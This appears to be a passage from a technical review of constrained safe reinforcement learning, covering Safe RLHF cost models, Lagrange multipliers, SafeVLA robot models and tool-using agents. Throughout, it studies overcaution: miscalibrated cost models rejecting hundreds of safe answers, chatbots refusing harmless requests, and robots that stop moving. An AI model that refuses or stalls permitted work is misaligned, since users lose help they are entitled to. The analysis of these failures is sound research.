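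The usual protection against forgetting hazards is to keep the old records in the training set. Zhang and colleagues do this because it stabilises adaptation, and FOSP adds its new experience to the offline data. By contrast, *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* discards records from older policies when its algorithm learns only from current behaviour. If an agent then avoids a hazard for long enough, the records of that hazard may disappear. None of these papers measures whether an agent forgot a hazard it had learned about.

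Keeping old records preserves false alarms as well as true ones. Suppose the robot opened the old drawer 50 times and broke a glass in 20 of them, and then opened the bread drawer 59 times without an accident. A critic that can't tell the drawers apart will estimate the risk at 20 out of 109, or about 0.18, which is still above a threshold of 0.1. The estimate would fall below the threshold only after more than 150 accident-free openings of the bread drawer. The engineer could instead give the critic an input that identifies the kitchen, or remove the drawer accidents from the data and keep the shelf accidents. Checking the critic's predictions for a list of known hazards after every round of training also helps, and it requires no risky trials.

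### Safer ways to gather evidence

Running 299 trials in a simulator breaks no real plates, but it measures the simulator's risk, which can differ from the real risk. Held and colleagues had to increase all torques by 30% and start at a limit of 1.8 newton metres instead of 0.1 when they moved their policy to the real robot, because its joints had much more friction than the simulated ones. Simulation is most useful for finding actions that are dangerous in every plausible version of the kitchen, and for choosing which of the other actions to try first.

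The engineer can also make real trials less harmful by having the robot practise with plastic plates or move slowly, as in the torque experiments. A drop then does little damage but still provides evidence. However, a clean lift at low speed is weak evidence that a fast one will succeed, so the engineer has to raise the speed in small steps and measure the failure rate again at each.

Supervised trials are harder to interpret because a person who presses a stop button to prevent an accident can't see whether one would have happened. Counting every stop as a failure overstates the risk, but leaving the stops out understates it. The robot may also come to depend on the help. One of the methods that Yang and colleagues compared with theirs trained under an expert policy that already knew the target task. It stayed safe throughout training, but the policy it learned wasn't safe when it acted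 alone. The robot therefore has to complete the final clean trials without its supervisor, ideally with expendable plates.

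## Cost models and multipliers in language models and robot foundation models

Developers of large language models use the same parts to train a chatbot to be helpful without giving harmful answers. The policy is the language model, the state is the user's prompt x, and the action is the whole answer y. An over-conservative chatbot refuses harmless requests or answers them too vaguely to be useful.

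### Safe RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on scores from a second model, which has learned what people prefer. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, split that score in two. Annotators ranked pairs of answers once for helpfulness and once for harmfulness. They also labelled an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as hate speech or theft. The reward model R learns from the helpfulness rankings. The cost model C learns from the harmfulness rankings and the labels, and gives positive scores to harmful answers and negative scores to harmless ones. Training then aims to:

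maximise E[R(y,x)] subject to E[C(y,x)] ≤ d

The limit d was 0 in the first of three training rounds and −3 in the other two. The cost model scores a finished answer and does not predict what happens afterward, so it is closer to a constraint model than to a cost critic.

The language model learns to maximise R − λC, while λ follows this rule:

ln λ ← ln λ + αλ(C̄ − d)

C̄ is a moving average of the cost model's scores. The last two rounds used α = 0.04. At that setting, a λ of 10 falls to 4.5 in a single update if the average score is 2 below the limit, but a λ of 0.1 rises by less than 1% if the average is 2 above it. The rule therefore corrects λ quickly when it is too high and slowly when it is too low, the reverse of the standard update. λ started at 1, 0.5 and 1 in the three rounds, so it was apparently not carried over from one round to the next.

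A bigger weakness is that C̄ comes from the cost model, so inflated scores also push λ up. Dai and colleagues can correct such errors between rounds by having annotators label the latest language model's answers and training a new cost model on those labels.

Over the three rounds, the share of harmful answers on the evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human judges rated the final model as more helpful than the original. Constrained training therefore does not necessarily reduce helpfulness. But some evaluation prompts came from the same attack-writing exercises that also supplied training prompts, so the results are weak evidence of how well the training transfers to unfamiliar requests.

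### Later versions and what transfers

Later work has changed most parts of the method. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) requires the cost limit to hold with high confidence. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the method to images and keeps its update for λ. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) replaces the cost model and uses a fixed penalty weight that applies only while the average cost exceeds the limit.

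All of these methods apply the penalty only during training. After release, the caution is in the language model's weights, and changing λ has no effect. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) instead leaves the language model frozen and trades off reward against cost while the model writes its answer.

Transfer can therefore happen in two ways. In the first, developers reuse a cost model on prompts unlike those it was trained on, and its errors affect the training of a new policy. This reuse is practical because Dai and colleagues released their cost models. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, uses one of them as its cost signal. It also caps the multiplier, which limits how much a biased score can increase the penalty.

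In the second case, a finished policy receives requests or tools that its training did not cover. Any excess caution comes from the policy's weights, so correcting the cost model helps only if the developers retrain the policy. Ordinary use won't correct the excess caution, because the weights are fixed and a refused request doesn't show whether the answer would have done harm.

### Cost models that misjudge new inputs

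Pandit and colleagues provide the most direct evidence of a cost model failing on new inputs. They ran the Safe RLHF model on 1,000 prompts from their own test set and scored its answers with the Safe RLHF cost model, which classified only 94 as safe. Human reviewers judged 86 of those to be safe. Of the same 1,000 answers, the reviewers judged 714 of those that Pandit and colleagues' own cost model classified as safe to be safe. The Safe RLHF cost model had therefore rejected at least 628 safe answers.

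The result was similar on XSTest, an outside benchmark of 450 prompts, some harmful and others that only look harmful. Using the Safe RLHF cost model's classifications, Pandit and colleagues counted 18 correct answers to harmless prompts and 14 correct refusals of harmful ones. Human reviewers counted 221 and 179 for the same responses.

Pandit and colleagues attribute the errors partly to trigger words. In one example, the cost model gave a harm score of 0.70 to a refusal that called an attack "dangerous and unethical". But a misplaced threshold could also explain why a model rejects nearly everything, including refusals. Dai and colleagues' cost models classified 84–96% of answers correctly on their own test data, so either the new prompts or a different way of interpreting the scores must have made a large difference.

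Pandit and colleagues' other explanation is less convincing. They argue that when a cost model ranks several harmless answers, the comparisons can outnumber the safety labels and push the cost of the worst one above zero. This assumes that training counts each label once. In Dai and colleagues' published loss function, every comparison includes the labels of both answers, so labels are counted more often as comparisons are added. If the model can score each answer freely and the rankings agree with the labels, that loss keeps the cost of every harmless answer below zero.

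The test also shows that an inaccurate cost model doesn't always make a policy over-conservative. Reviewers confirmed 714 answers as safe and found 667 of them helpful. The Safe RLHF model had finished training before it was given these prompts, so the cost model's errors on them could not affect it. The errors would become a danger if developers used the old cost model to train a new model on these prompts. Because the cost model also rejects refusals, the new model might learn to avoid certain words more than to refuse.

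*Safety as a Budget* (2026) finds that when developers add a safety limit to the training of models that process images and text, the bias of an off-the-shelf scorer, not the chosen limit, determines how the controller adjusts λ. Suppose the limit is a 5% rate of harmful answers and the scorer overstates the rate by 10 percentage points. A model that gives harmful answers 2% of the time appears to do so 12% of the time, so λ keeps rising.

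The remedy is to label a few hundred training answers by hand and use them to fit a map from raw scores to calibrated ones. The map preserves the order of the scores, much as rescaling a cost critic on a small target sample does.

The paper also found that λ could have no effect under GRPO, a training method that compares several answers to the same prompt and divides their scores by the spread of those scores. If the answers differ only in cost, doubling λ doubles both the penalty and the spread, so the policy update stays the same. With both problems fixed, the rate of harmful answers on held-out prompts was 4.8%, versus 8.9% under standard GRPO. This is evidence that calibration can make training safer, but a lower harm rate doesn't show whether the model also answered more of the harmless requests.

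### Penalties that are too heavy

To test the effect of a wrong penalty weight, Dai and colleagues kept the same cost model and replaced the adjustable λ with seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 5, 10 and 100 reduced harm but also helpfulness, and weights of 0.01 and 0.5 did the opposite. Weights of 1 and 2 did better but fell short of the adjustable λ. GPT-4 judged these comparisons. None of the weights came from an earlier task, so the experiment shows the effect of a poor weight but not how often transfer produces one.

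Pandit and colleagues' penalty can have a high weight because it switches off once the average cost is within the limit. They prove that the average cost exceeds the limit by at most ε if the weight is at least R_max/ε, where R_max is the largest possible reward. For R_max = 10 and ε = 0.1, the weight would have to be at least 100, though in practice they use a moderate one. But whether the penalty switches off depends on the estimated cost, so if a reused cost model rated most harmless answers as harmful, the penalty might never switch off.

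In human comparisons on 1,172 prompts, their model had a win rate of 54% against Safe RLHF for helpfulness and 59% for harmlessness, with ties counted as half a win. Because they changed both the cost model and the penalty, the comparison can't show which change was responsible.

### Robot models under changed conditions

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a large model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. In *SafeVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained such models in simulated homes with a cost limit and adjustable multipliers. The costs came from rules in the simulator, such as a cost of 1 for touching a hot stove, so there was no learned cost model to misjudge new situations.

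They compared the result with FLaRe, which trains for task success alone, and with a version of FLaRe that subtracts costs from the reward. They then changed the colours, the lighting, the materials, or all three. The table gives success rate / cost per episode, with the last column averaging over the four changed conditions:

| Task | FLaRe | FLaRe with cost penalty | SafeVLA | SafeVLA, changed appearance |
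|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2% / 12.4 | 75.0% / 4.8 | 86.5% / 1.9 | 82.3% / 2.9 |
| Pick up an object | 91.2% / 7.1 | 91.8% / 7.5 | 92.8% / 0.4 | 91.2% / 0.9 |
| Find and fetch | 60.5% / 43.4 | 45.0% / 18.2 | 63.7% / 8.1 | 61.2% / 11.1 |

SafeVLA's success rate fell by 1.5 to 4.2 percentage points when the surroundings looked different, and its average cost rose on every task. (The paper also gives its normal cost for fetching as 9.0, which would make the rise on that task smaller.) Excess caution should have lowered the cost, so the robot more likely misread the altered scenes.

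Zhang and colleagues conclude that the learned safety largely persists under these changes. But for finding objects, they set the cost limit at roughly 2.3, which is 20% of FLaRe's cost of about 11.6, and the cost exceeded that limit in all four changed conditions.

The cost penalty reduced FLaRe's success on two of the three tasks, with the largest drop, 15.5 percentage points, on fetching. SafeVLA shows that higher success was possible at lower cost. The penalised robot still doesn't count as over-conservative under the working test, because its costs were far above SafeVLA's limits. In a further comparison, the adjustable multipliers achieved more success than any fixed penalty that met the limit.

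Zhang and colleagues also gave the robots new goals and unfamiliar instructions, and almost every attempt failed. SafeVLA had an average cost of 2.20, compared with 71.68 for FLaRe. It typically explored for a while and then largely stopped moving. Stopping loses nothing when a task is impossible, but it is over-conservative when the task is only difficult. With so few successes, this test doesn't show whether SafeVLA would also stop on difficult tasks that it could complete.

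*ShieldVLA* (2026) argues that training with multipliers often leaves robots either unsafe or overly conservative. Its method trains for reward where a learned safety critic predicts that the robot can stay safe, and for recovery near danger. Across five benchmarks, the paper reports 57% less safety cost than SafeVLA and a success rate 0.13 higher. SafeVLA therefore missed some achievable success, but caution is unlikely to be the main reason because its cost was also higher. ShieldVLA's safety scores come from a model that rates images against a rubric, and that model could score new scenes incorrectly in a way that SafeVLA's simulator rules would not.

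*SafeLoop* (2026) comes closer to testing a transferred safety component. Its risk predictor warns of hazards, and a separate decider chooses whether to return the robot to an earlier state. The researchers trained the decider on one family of tasks and tested it on others, but they trained the predictor on several families. A variant that stopped the robot whenever the predictor detected a risk had a success rate near zero. This shows that success depends heavily on how the robot responds to a warning. It doesn't show that the predictor overstated danger, because the warnings may have been correct.

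*A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (2026), which uses SafeVLA's tasks and trained models, points out that an episode's cost may be misleadingly low because the episode ended before the robot reached its goal. The paper therefore reports success and episode length alongside cost.

### Tool-using agents and harmless requests

A language model that can search files or send emails is over-conservative when it refuses to use a tool for a harmless task. Most recent safety training for such agents doesn't use a cost limit with a multiplier. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) combines safety and usefulness in a single reward. *RUBAS* (2026) scores each attempt against a rubric written for that case. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) describes other methods that train for both safety and usefulness, including one in which the agent asks the user to confirm sensitive actions.

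The mix of training examples could make these agents too cautious even without an inherited cost estimate. RUBAS trains on 2,000 harmful cases, 235 sensitive ones and only 118 harmless ones (5% of the total). It includes the harmless cases to limit excessive refusal and also tests the agents on ordinary function calls.

Some language models refuse few harmless requests in tests. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) tested three commercial models, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, on requests that involved a tool. The models accepted 93–99% of harmless requests for summaries, but also 21–44% of harmful requests. All three are now older. The result also doesn't show whether transferred costs caused the refusals, since a refusal could come from any part of a model's training.

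*AgentBoundary* (2026) distinguishes more carefully between causes of failure. It counts a failed harmless task as over-refusal only if the record shows that the agent mistook the task for something unsafe or forbidden, not if the agent simply couldn't use the tool.

No published study appears to have trained a tool-using agent with a learned cost model and a multiplier, given it unfamiliar tools, and measured how many harmless tasks it failed to complete as a result.
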